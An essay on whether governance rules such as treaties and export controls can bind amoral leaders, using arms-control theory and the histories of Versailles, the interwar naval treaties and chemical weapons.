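# Whether AI governance can work against leaders who are not guided by moral principles

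## How rules can bind leaders who have no scruples

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, trade controls and voluntary commitments by which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it relies partly on good faith. A government that signs a declaration on military AI, or passes a law about its own use of the technology, often has considerable freedom to ignore that commitment, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has done so. Whether such rules can work against leaders who are not guided by moral principles is therefore a practical question as well as a philosophical one.

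An unscrupulous leader is one who follows a rule only when doing so serves their own interests. This definition doesn't depend on the type of state, since voters can elect such a leader and an autocrat may sincerely hold some principles.

Most of the evidence on whether rules can bind leaders without scruples comes from arms control for weapons older than AI. Arms control is any agreed limit on making, testing, holding or using weapons. Sibylle Bauer, writing on conventional arms, also includes limits on transfers between states and softer measures such as exchanges of information. States have practised arms control for over a century, mostly with rivals they distrusted, so their record is the best guide to what rules can do without goodwill.

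### Three reasons for keeping a rule

A government that has agreed not to build a certain missile may keep to the agreement for several reasons. Its leaders may think the missile is wrong, expect a rival to build one in response, or fear losing a benefit the agreement brought them. Or they may be unable to build it because nobody will sell them the engines. Only the first of these reasons requires a moral leader. Treaties work mostly through leaders' hopes and fears about consequences. Export controls, which are national laws that ban the sale of listed goods and services abroad or require a license for it, work mostly by taking away the ability to break the rule.

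Governments that follow an agreement for different reasons look alike from outside, so compliance here means behaviour that matches what the agreement requires, whatever the motive. The motive matters when circumstances change. A leader who complied out of fear of a rival's response will reconsider once the rival weakens, and a leader who complied for lack of engines will start building what the agreement forbids once a supplier is available.

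Immanuel Kant argued in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his 1795 essay on peace between states, that a state can govern people through consequences without relying on their morals. Some people thought that a republic would need a nation of angels, but Kant wrote that the problem of organising a state can be solved "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent." His devils all need laws for their own preservation, though each would secretly like to be exempt. The task is to set their selfish aims against one another so that they act in public as if they had no such aims. A devil who would gladly steal still wants a court that protects his own goods, so he will help to keep the court going. Kant expected good morals to follow from a good constitution rather than produce it.

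The Scottish philosopher David Hume had argued something similar earlier in the century. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, he endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man a knave who pursues only private interest. He found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and "false in fact", and offered two reasons. People act less honestly for a party than for themselves, he thought, because the party will approve of whatever helps it. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest sways the majority, the whole body acts as though no member cared about the public. On this account, a state can act selfishly even if its leader is not a knave.

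Hume also described a case of restraint that no superior power enforced. The House of Commons of his day controlled the money and could have stripped the crown of its remaining powers one by one. He argued that it held back because the crown had many offices to hand out and most members stood to lose personally from taking those powers. Some people called this corruption, but Hume thought some degree of it was necessary to preserve the constitution.

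### What is missing between states

Kant's devils live in a state that can enforce its laws, but governments have no such authority above them. Kant held that independent neighbours are in a state of war unless a federation prevents hostilities, and in *Toward Perpetual Peace* he described standing armies as a constant threat that pushes other states to arm. Yet he preferred this condition to a single world monarchy, which he expected to become a despotism and then collapse. Instead of an enforcer, he relied on a balance among rivals and on trade, which gives even amoral governments a financial reason to prevent wars. He admitted that this guarantee was too weak to support predictions.

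Rival states have to enforce their treaties themselves. They must notice any breach and make the state that committed it worse off than if it had complied.

Kant's condition that the devils be intelligent also excludes some leaders. One kind wants to survive and prosper but underestimates the chance of being caught or the strength of the response. Another kind judges the odds correctly but accepts ruin because it values some goal more than survival. Kant himself wrote that the love of glory drives men to war apart from any selfish motive, which is hard to reconcile with his picture of devils who act from self-interest.

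Dodge (2026), a sceptic of arms control, argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that American negotiators wrongly assume foreign leaders understand rationality as Washington does, when differing strategic cultures and personal experience probably lead them to define it differently. The point is fair, but a leader bent on conquest, whose aims an American negotiator does not share, can still weigh consequences, and the prospect of a large enough loss can still change what that leader does. Deterrence fails only when the leader misjudges the loss or does not mind it.

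### How states watch one another

Verification means judging from evidence whether a party complies. States gather this evidence through unilateral monitoring, which uses satellites, spies or open sources without the other state's help, and through cooperative monitoring, in which the other state helps by allowing inspections or sensors or by handing over data.

How well monitoring works depends on what is being monitored. Warships are easy to identify because they are large and look unlike anything civilians use. Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, is much harder to judge by observation because a factory, aircraft or computer may be serving a purely civilian purpose. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this contrast to argue that, without inspections, states should find warships easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar military effect.

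What a limit bans also affects how intrusive inspections must be. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning existing material into bombs. Production is slow and takes a few large plants. Bomb-making is quick and small in scale, and a state could do it at many military bases and pass it off as tests of ordinary explosives. A ban on bomb-making would therefore require far more intrusive inspections to give the same confidence that the state was complying.

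### When cheating pays

Coe and Vaynman turn these intuitions into a model of two rival governments, A and B, that bargain repeatedly over a disputed stake. In each period, A either offers B a share of the stake or takes a costly step against B, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to try to arm in secret. An attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, B's new strength becomes known at once, and A has to offer B more from then on. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ.

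Without an agreement, B arms and keeps its territory closed, and A either tolerates this or responds by arming or going to war. Both outcomes waste resources that the two sides could have divided. In a deal, B promises not to arm and A promises B a better share. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and both return to the wasteful rivalry.

Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal without inspections can hold only if

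δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. G is how much more B gets from being armed than from being caught and punished by A. The term includes λ because B obtains G only if the attempt succeeds, and δ, the weight that the players put on the future, because B obtains G only in the next period. B incurs k now.

The left-hand side is what B puts at risk. S is the surplus from the deal, meaning what is left after both sides receive what they would get without it. A can offer B at most S as a reward for complying, because A would do better to walk away than to offer more. B loses the reward if the arming succeeds and A sees the result, which has probability λ, or if the arming fails and A detects it, which has probability τ(1 − λ).

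As an illustration, with numbers that are not Coe and Vaynman's, let δ be 0.95, k be 0.2 and S be 3, and suppose that secret arming succeeds one time in ten and brings a gain of 8. The temptation is then −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 8, or 0.56. The amount at risk is 0.95 × 3 × (0.10 + 0.90τ), or 0.285 + 2.565τ. The two are equal when τ is 0.107, so A must have at least an 11% chance per period of detecting a failed attempt.

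| Chance that arming succeeds (λ) | Gain from being armed (G) | Surplus from the deal (S) | Detection needed per period (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 3 | none |
| 0.10 | 8 | 3 | about 11% |
| 0.10 | 14 | 3 | about 33% |
| 0.15 | 14 | 3 | about 56% |
| 0.10 | 14 | 6 | about 11% |

When the prize is small, B complies even if A has no chance of catching a failed attempt, because a successful one would reveal itself and end a profitable arrangement. A needs better intelligence services when the prize is bigger or B can reach it sooner. Doubling the value of the deal, as in the last row, lowers the chance of detection A needs from a third to about a ninth.

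The risk of detection can also deter leaders even if detection would often come too late. In the 11% case, a leader who cheated in every period would still have about a 50% chance of acquiring the weapon before getting caught. Cheating is not worth the risk because of what the leader would lose if caught first.

The formula has no term for honesty. Coe and Vaynman say that with good enough monitoring, the parties do not need to trust each other, and it makes no difference whether one of them wants to overturn the existing order. This is Kant's argument about the devils in algebraic form, except that there are no police to enforce the rules.

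This assumes that A acts on what it finds. Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, observed that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. He examined four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political response, military steps to restore the position that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. In a 1961 article, he posed the problem as "After detection—what?", and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, still called it the fundamental question about compliance.

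If A responds to only half of the failed attempts it detects, the 33% requirement becomes 66% and the 56% requirement rises above 100%, so even perfect surveillance could not sustain the deal. Dodge thinks democracies normally respond weakly, because a government that has staked its reputation on a treaty does not want to tell voters that the treaty has failed.

### Why inspections help, and why a state may refuse them

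If satellites and spies cannot provide the necessary τ, B can make up the difference by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that, in principle, some level of inspection would support a deal however strong the temptation, provided inspections revealed B's arming to A and nothing else. In the illustrative case, with certain detection, a success rate of one in ten and a surplus of 3, B would comply for any gain up to about 32, which is more than the entire disputed stake of 20, added up over all future periods.

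This result holds even if A responds slowly and weakly. A would immediately see the other side start arming and would respond just as slowly as it would have without an agreement, so the agreement leaves A no worse off militarily. Until then, both sides save the cost of the race.

But access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets useful to an enemy. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Any agreement with inspections must give A enough access that secretly arming is not worth the risk for B, but not so much that A would rather use what it has learned to strike B or outbuild it. If each increase in access reveals a great deal, the least access A can accept is more than B can safely grant, and the two sides reach no agreement.

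An inspecting state's lack of scruples is as much of an obstacle to arms control as the inspected state's. A state willing to give up a weapon might still refuse inspections, because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what its inspectors see. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman explain Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors in Iraq this way.

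The trade-off is hardest for secretive governments. Inspectors learn little that isn't already public in a country where a free press reports on military affairs and civilian firms own the relevant plants. But if the army owns the plants and also protects the ruler, a visit may expose corruption, disloyal officers or the ruler's security arrangements. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral body could do the inspecting and report only whether the state complies, provided that both sides believe it to be impartial and secure against spies. They also suggest that better sensors could make inspections unnecessary for some weapons.

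Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on negotiations over Iraq's weapons, on the great powers between the world wars and on the Cold War. Arms races in those settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, which indicates how much was at stake but not how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman picked the cases for variety, not at random. The evidence is strongest where officials wrote at the time that they feared what inspectors would see.

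### The dispute over arms control between enemies

The most radical objection is that leaders without scruples would not sign a treaty that could bind them, even if one could be designed. Colin Gray called this the arms control paradox in *House of Cards* (1992). He argued that the more strongly two nations are moved to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting the means. Friendly states can agree easily but have no need to. Dodge quotes a later book in which Gray wrote that the antagonism that creates the need for arms control "is the very reason why arms control must fail".

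Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies the thesis to the present. He points out that the United States neither wants nor needs arms agreements with Britain or France, while Russia and China are arming to change an international order that America wants to keep. Because their weapons serve that purpose, Russia and China will not accept limits that matter. On this view, the moral character of leaders hardly matters, since scrupulous enemies would refuse too. Dodge adds that unscrupulous enemies may sign an agreement to constrain a more law-abiding rival. She does not reject every agreement, but she wants an official "red team" to challenge the assumptions behind each American negotiation.

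The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin had offered an answer to Gray thirty years earlier. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), they argued that even potential enemies share interests in the military field itself. Robert Jervis stresses how strong this claim was in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991). Although everyone accepted that Washington and Moscow might have something to discuss, few expected them to find common ground on weapons, where their conflict seemed most complete.

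The standard example is the fear of surprise attack. If each side's missiles are easy to destroy on the ground, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis, even when both prefer peace. Both gain if the missiles become harder to destroy, and each can see this without liking the other or giving up any of its ambitions. In a 1960 essay that the journal *Daedalus* reprinted in 2005, Schelling called for military collaboration with potential enemies and thought that openly acknowledged distrust might make it easier. He remarked that ancient despots kept the peace with people they hated by exchanging hostages and drinking wine from the same glass.

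The two camps disagree about how hostility affects cooperation. Gray thinks growing hostility crowds out agreement. Schelling and Halperin think two states in deep conflict over territory or ideology can still both lose from a particular weapon or a particular way of deploying it. Jervis falls between them. He grants that some cooperation remains possible with a highly aggressive state, but he thinks the room for it shrinks and that most wars arise from political quarrels that limits on weapons cannot settle. He also criticises the early theorists for leaving out how a leader rates the prospect of continued peace. A dissatisfied state that expects its position to worsen may rationally attack for a slight advantage. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a leader who sees little benefit in the deal would not lose much by breaking it.

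The timing of arms control agreements is one kind of evidence that could help decide between the two views. Agreements that follow a political thaw support Gray's view, while agreements that rivals reach when relations are bad, and then keep, support Schelling and Halperin's. Jervis, writing as the Cold War ended, judged that recent progress in arms control owed more to change inside the Soviet Union than to clever technical proposals, which supports Gray's view for those years.

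Comparing different weapons is more informative because the level of hostility stays the same. Two enemies may agree to limit one weapon and, at the same moment, fail to limit another. Gray's paradox offers no obvious explanation for this, but Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that limits should appear where a state can watch its rival from outside, or where inspectors would learn little beyond whether the rival is complying.

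Evidence that a rule binds leaders must also show that it changed what they did. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, reports the criticism that treaties merely ratify the existing balance of forces. A leader who gives up a weapon that the army never wanted has complied but sacrificed nothing, so the case is not evidence of restraint. The best evidence is a plan that a government wanted, could have carried out and shelved because of the rule. Such evidence is rare because it usually lies in closed archives, and Maurer notes that historians have few Soviet documents to work with. He also warns that parties sign for different purposes. One may want fewer weapons, another a steadier balance and a third an advantage over its rival, so a treaty can succeed by one standard and fail by another.

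Sceptics can make their view impossible to refute by declaring every treaty that worked unnecessary, and defenders can do the same by blaming every failure on poor monitoring. Avoiding this requires establishing, separately from the outcome, what the rule demanded, what the leader stood to gain by breaking it, who could have seen a breach, and what consequences the leader had reason to expect.

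## German rearmament and the naval treaties between the world wars

The victors of the First World War disarmed Germany through the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, which gave their inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, but Germany evaded the treaty from the start. The victors also limited their own fleets through the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. These treaties provided for no inspectors, but the naval powers mostly kept to them until Japan gave formal notice and left.

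### What Versailles required

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 volunteers, including at most 4,000 officers. The Allies banned conscription and set terms of service at 12 years for soldiers and 25 for officers, so that Germany could not train large numbers of young men through short periods of service. They abolished the General Staff, which planned Germany's wars, and banned tanks, heavy artillery, military aircraft, submarines and chemical weapons. The navy could keep six battleships, six light cruisers, 12 destroyers and 12 torpedo boats. Germany also had to keep troops and fortifications out of the Rhineland, along its western border.

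Germany took no part in the negotiations, and the Allies rejected most of the changes it requested. Its government signed because a refusal risked invasion. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), German politicians, soldiers and workers alike thought the terms illegitimate, and many people doubted that Germany had lost a war fought mostly on foreign soil. The Allies had presented German disarmament as a first step towards limits for every nation. No general limits followed, and German officials cited this when they asked for looser terms.

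The treaty also had gaps. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the French commander, had wanted it to control Germany's military spending, but the final text did not. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, notes that Germany took advantage of this by investing heavily in military research. The treaty did not expressly forbid German companies from developing weapons in plants they owned abroad.

### The inspectors

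The Allies set up separate control commissions for the army, the navy and aviation, at German expense. Tanner counts about 400 Allied officers, 1,000 support staff and 33,381 inspections between 1919 and 1927. By the spring of 1922, Germany had destroyed more than 5.8 million rifles, 104,000 machine guns and 13,000 aircraft.

Nobody could say what share of the total this was, because the German army had disposed of many weapons before the inspectors began counting. A German liaison committee, first headed by a general who strongly opposed the treaty, delayed visits and usually gave advance warning of surprise ones. The inspectors responded by paying informers up to 2.5% of the value of any hidden weapons they revealed. At one plant in Saxony, Allied officers found 600 concealed gun barrels.

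Threats of occupation worked better than complaints. In 1921, Britain and France threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and by that autumn Germany had met most of the disarmament terms. French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, but over unpaid reparations rather than disarmament. Germany responded by refusing to cooperate with French and Belgian inspectors, and inspections all but stopped.

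When inspections resumed, the officers made more than 2,000 visits in five months and found that Germany had complied in 95% of cases. That figure overstates Germany's compliance, because some of the violations in the remaining 5% were serious. The army had rebuilt its General Staff under the name Truppenamt, or Troops Office, and was training short-term volunteers. Arms factories had not fully converted to civilian work.

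### Rearmament beyond the inspectors' reach

These violations began under the Weimar Republic, the elected government that ruled Germany until Hitler took power in 1933. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, ran it largely free of civilian control and paid for forbidden projects with money hidden from the government. Accounts differ on how much ministers knew. The historian Ian Johnson writes in War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* that the government was largely unaware of the army's work in the Soviet Union. Koch and colleagues find strong evidence that Gustav Stresemann knew and approved of many of the violations. Stresemann was chancellor in 1923 and then foreign minister for six years, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize for his diplomacy in those years.

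The Soviet Union was the obvious partner because it shared Germany's hostility to Poland, had no stake in the treaty, and lay outside the inspectors' jurisdiction. After the two countries restored relations in 1922, their armies first tried to build German weapons in Soviet factories, but most of these ventures failed. They then set up joint bases for training and testing, where the Soviets gained German technology and instruction.

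Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers worked at a secret air base at Lipetsk, about 500 kilometres south-east of Moscow, where German aircraft makers also tested prototypes. Engineers from Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. tested tanks alongside Soviet officers at Kama, near Kazan. At Tomka, near Samara, scientists from both countries tested poison gas and ways of spreading it. The German army concluded that gas did not suit the fast-moving warfare it was planning.

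German designers also worked in friendlier countries, building submarines in the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and Turkey, and Krupp developed artillery and tanks in Sweden. Inside Germany, Krupp's designers worked under a false name and called their tanks "tractors".

Johnson argues in the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German Soviet alliance* that Germany could not have started the Second World War without the work done in the Soviet Union, and that almost every tank it had at the outbreak drew on engineering done there. Tanner, who is more cautious, writes that even if Germany had mobilised everyone it trained illegally, its forces would have been smaller than France's active army alone, and they had no heavy weapons. He gives more weight to the secret research and testing. The two accounts are compatible if the bases mainly provided designs and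 instructors rather than an army. Johnson's stronger claim is hard to test because Hitler closed the bases in 1933, which left German industry six years to develop weapons at home.

### What the Allies knew

The Allies knew about many of Germany's violations. In December 1924, their inspectors reported the revived General Staff, the volunteers, the excess equipment and the unconverted factories. The following June, the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) carried a Reuter summary of a published commission report that accused Germany of obstruction, secret arms stocks and military training for young people. On 3 December 1926, the *Manchester Guardian* exposed munitions shipments from Soviet Russia. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, then described the violations to the German parliament.

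Two months later, on 31 January 1927, the Allies withdrew the military commission. They had already closed the naval commission in 1924 and ended air inspections in 1926, according to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*. Hansard's *Peace Treaties Disarmament* records that Austen Chamberlain, Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament the commissions had done their work to an extent the Allies considered "on the whole satisfactory and adequate". Foch had announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *International Momentous Transition* said that this was untrue and that he knew it, but that Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe and the Allies were right to accept this.

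The military commission's final report went to the archives of the League of Nations, the international body that took over supervising Germany. It was still there in November 1933, ten months after Hitler came to power, when the British minister Anthony Eden told Parliament that publishing it was a matter for the League (Hansard, 1933). Parts of it reached the press that week through a Belgian senator. According to *Germany's Obligations* (Papers Past), they described hidden weapons, militarised police and new fortifications.

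The Allies failed to act mainly because they wanted different things. Many in Britain had come to think the Treaty of Versailles too harsh, and the British government worried more about communism and French dominance than about German rearmament. France wanted strict enforcement but, after its occupation of the Ruhr, felt unable to act without Britain. The United States had helped write the treaty but declined to ratify it. Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* shows how weak the partnership between Britain and France was. A draft alliance between them was almost ready to sign in 1922, but it collapsed when the French prime minister resigned, and British officers were soon planning for a possible war against France.

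In return, Germany accepted the demilitarised Rhineland in the Locarno treaties of 1925, this time by negotiation. A British member of the commission, Brigadier Morgan, later called the inspectors' departure the price of Locarno. Such a bargain with a weak and apparently friendly republic was defensible, but the Allies never made the benefits depend on disarmament. They left the northern Rhineland in January 1926, admitted Germany to the League that September and then withdrew the inspectors, all with known violations unresolved. The League had the right to order investigations by majority vote but ordered none.

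### Hitler's open repudiation

Hitler at first kept rearmament secret while greatly expanding it. Krupp had orders to deliver 100 tanks by March 1934 and another 650 a year later. In March 1935, Hitler publicly rejected the disarmament clauses, brought back conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions. His air minister, Hermann Göring, announced the formation of an air force.

Britain, France and Italy condemned the move in April but took no action. In June, Britain signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which allowed Germany a fleet of up to 35% of British tonnage. British leaders did not expect to stop Germany from building a navy and hoped to limit its size. The agreement legitimised the submarines that Versailles had banned and ended Britain's joint stance with France and Italy after two months. Hitler renounced it in April 1939, before Germany had built up to the limit.

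In March 1936, Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland. France appeared ready to use force only if Britain joined, and Britain referred the matter to the League. Both governments greatly overestimated German strength, which Hitler had worked hard to exaggerate. Germany, which had earlier hidden weapons from the inspectors, was now hiding how few it had.

### Counting battleships from outside

At Washington in 1922, five naval powers agreed to limit their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and their aircraft carriers.

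| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ratio between the three largest navies was therefore 5:5:3. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the five powers agreed to build almost none for ten years. In return for Japan accepting the smaller share, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines.

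The treaty changed what governments built. Japan had begun work on a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. It sank the unfinished battleship *Tosa* as a target and turned two other hulls into aircraft carriers, while the United States and Britain scrapped or cancelled ships of their own. This is a rare case of governments shelving plans they had already started to carry out. Cost was also a strong reason to stop, though each navy would have found it hard to stop alone.

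The naval treaties needed no inspectors because capital ships took years to build and usually stood in the open during construction. Coe and Vaynman found that British, American and French officials said so at the time. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship before long "from one source or another". It accepted that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage, but thought these hardly mattered because a large excess would be noticed.

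The record mostly supports the Admiralty's view. While the treaties were in force, governments kept to the limits on the number of capital ships and cheated slightly, mainly on weight. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their 10,000-ton limit by a tenth or more. Outsiders could count ships much more easily than they could measure them. Germany told Britain that the battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons but built her at more than 41,000. Once free of the treaties, Japan hid the true size of the *Yamato*, a battleship of over 60,000 tons, from foreign navies.

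Ships that the Washington treaty did not limit were a bigger problem than cheating. The treaty capped the size of individual cruisers but set no total for cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so navies competed in building cruisers. It also did not cover carriers below 10,000 tons, and Japan designed the *Ryujo* to stay under that threshold. In the London treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan closed the carrier loophole and set totals for the smaller classes, though France and Italy did not accept those totals. Surface warships of up to 600 tons remained exempt, and Japan designed torpedo boats to fit the exemption. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaties reduced spending on large warships for over a decade while other kinds of arming continued.

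Japan's support for the naval limits declined gradually. Johnson attributes this partly to resentment of its unequal treatment, including the naval ratios and a 1924 American immigration law aimed at Japanese people. In 1931, Japanese army officers seized Manchuria without their government's consent, and the next year a prime minister who tried to restore civilian control was assassinated. In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The treaty had not changed Japan's ambitions, but the notice period gave its rivals two years to prepare. Britain laid down two new battleships the day after the limits expired, and Japan began the *Yamato* in November 1937.

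### Why Britain refused inspection of armies and air forces

The great powers also discussed limits on land and air forces but agreed on none. Both were dual-use, because a country with conscription could quickly expand its army from trained civilians, and a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Any limit would have needed inspectors, and British and French officials knew from their experience in Germany that inspection could work.

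Coe and Vaynman use cabinet papers to show why Britain refused to admit inspectors. In 1932, the Admiralty warned that inspection might reveal that stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France saw how little Britain had, it would stop believing Britain's promise, made at Locarno, to defend it against Germany. American officials similarly worried about letting Japan see how poorly they had defended the Philippines.

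Britain, a democracy, thus refused inspection because it had too few weapons. The papers do not show that inspection was the only obstacle. France wanted security guarantees before it would disarm, and Tanner blames this demand for blocking the League's disarmament talks for a decade.

### What failed at Versailles

Germany had an elected government for the first 13 years that it violated the Treaty of Versailles, so dictatorship cannot explain why the violations began. Hitler went much further, but he too hid his rearmament for two years while Germany was weak, as a leader would if he feared the response. This history supports a narrower conclusion than the one opponents of arms control often draw from Versailles, which is that treaties bind only the law-abiding. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) use Versailles to make that argument against limits on AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would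 Be a Disastrous Mistake*.

Detection was only partly effective. The inspectors could destroy weapons inside Germany, but they could not inspect Lipetsk or a shipyard in Spain, and after 1927 they could not inspect anything. Still, they found enough to justify action in 1924, and Hitler announced his violations himself in 1935. Better monitoring would have made little difference to governments that had decided not to respond.

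The terms of the Versailles treaty made it harder to enforce. Almost nobody in Germany wanted to keep them, and Germany gained little from them, whereas the 1922 naval treaty had limited Japan's rivals as well as Japan. General Wilhelm Groener, a former German defence minister, argued in 1933 that the ban on conscription had driven young men into paramilitary groups, including the Nazis. He had an interest in blaming the treaty, but Tanner also concludes that the humiliation of foreign inspection eventually outweighed its security gains. A milder treaty might have been easier to enforce against the Weimar Republic. It probably would not have satisfied Hitler, and Koch and colleagues find it hard to imagine anything short of armed conflict ending his rearmament.

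The naval treaties do not prove that a treaty can bind such a leader either, because Japan signed them under civilian governments and left once the military had become dominant. The comparison with Versailles is also imperfect, since warships are easier to monitor than soldiers and Japan negotiated as a victor.

The Treaty of Versailles did delay German rearmament. This was partly because of poverty, as the Weimar Republic could not have afforded the Kaiser's army in any case. But the inspections also slowed rearmament. After the inspectors left, Krupp moved its secret design office back to its main works in Essen, research sped up, and production of banned weapons began to accelerate. Even so, the German troops who entered the Rhineland in 1936 were so few and badly equipped that, according to Koch and colleagues, historians agree French or British forces could quickly have driven them out.

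## Chemical weapons from the Second World War to Syria

The treaties of Versailles, Washington and London limited the weapons that a state could own, whereas the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of poison gas and germs in war. States could still develop, make and store both. Several states, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. The Protocol did not cover a government's use of these weapons against its own people, and it provided for no inspections or penalties. The United States signed it but did not ratify it until 1975.

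A ban on use is easier to monitor than a ban on possession, because victims usually know they have been gassed. But the Protocol did not oblige anyone to help them. A country's main protection was to have gas of its own, so the great powers stockpiled it. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* puts their stocks in the Second World War at more than 400,000 tons.

### Why Hitler did not use nerve agents in battle

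In 1936, a team led by the German chemist Gerhard Schrader made tabun, the first nerve agent, while looking for insecticides. Nerve agents disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles and can kill within minutes. The same team made sarin two years later. Germany produced at least 12,000 tons of tabun during the war, according to *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents*. The Allies had no nerve agents and did not know that Germany did. Yet Hitler did not use them, even in June 1944, when Allied troops crowded onto the beaches of Normandy.

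Moral objections to gas cannot explain Hitler's refusal to use sarin against enemy forces, since his government was using gas to murder people in extermination camps. Some writers have suggested that he refused because he remembered being gassed in 1918. Bangor Daily News' *Hitler gassed Jews during WWII but refused to use sarin against military* (2017) treats this as speculation, and adds that his officers pleaded with him to use sarin.

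The best-documented decision about using gas came in May 1943, after the German defeat at Stalingrad, when Hitler consulted Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and the chemist Otto Ambros. HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* retells the meeting from Speer's memoirs. Ambros warned that the Allies could make far more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler replied that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros said he had reason to think that other countries knew of it, because its chemistry had appeared in publications and patents, and Hitler abruptly left.

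Ambros was wrong. Frank Dinan, a chemistry professor, searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun, and the German patent was secret. Dinan concludes that Ambros deliberately misled Hitler. Ambros had reason to know better, but the evidence doesn't show whether he meant to mislead. Ambros and Speer both stood trial at Nuremberg and benefited from a story that they had prevented gas warfare.

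In testimony reproduced by PHDN, Ambros also recalled telling Hitler that if Germany used the new gases, other countries would soon copy them and outproduce it. The Allies could also have retaliated at once with mustard gas, and by 1943 their bombers were reaching German cities. Hermann Göring, the air force commander, said at Nuremberg that the German army depended too heavily on horses to withstand a gas attack, according to Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen*. Hitler's mistake about tabun therefore added to an existing threat of retaliation.

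Fear of retaliation explains less about the first years of the war. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that Germany began the war with few of its newest agents in deliverable form. Conventional attacks were succeeding and raw materials were running short, so the army gave gas a low priority.

In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald accept that threats of retaliation and armies' unreadiness both mattered, but argue that each needs explaining. Armies were unready partly because years of public and legal condemnation had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. Leaders who accepted the firebombing of cities had no obvious reason to fear gas more, unless politicians had already singled it out as a weapon nobody should use. On this account, a norm can restrain leaders who do not share it by shaping the armies they inherit. The argument fits 1939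 better than 1944, when Germany had thousands of tons of the nerve agent tabun.

It is harder to explain by fear of retaliation why the United States did not use gas in the Pacific. Price and Tannenwald point out that gas would have worked very well against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, and they see no threat that Japan would have retaliated with gas. American troops used flamethrowers instead. The United States was not bound by the Protocol, though President Roosevelt had publicly promised not to use gas first.

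Revulsion against inhumane weapons is not enough either, because governments had condemned gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilian targets before the war, and only the restraint on gas lasted. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) attributes the difference to officers' beliefs about the right way to fight. Officers used enemy incidents as a reason to escalate when the weapon suited those beliefs, and played them down when it did not.

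Sceptics think no norm is needed to explain why armies have avoided gas. ACOUP's *Collections* (2020) compares gas to the bomber airship, which armies abandoned because it did not work in modern warfare. Price and Tannenwald, however, argue that military staffs often judged gas useful. Winston Churchill, Britain's prime minister, thought it might be useful too. In July 1944, he asked his military chiefs to study gassing Germany and dismissed the moral objections. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate.

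### Ethiopia, Iran and the Kurds

Italy had ratified the Protocol, but from December 1935 its aircraft attacked Ethiopian soldiers and civilians with mustard gas. Ethiopia had no gas and almost no air force. The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions on Italy over the invasion, but they excluded oil, which Italy needed most. The League lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had won.

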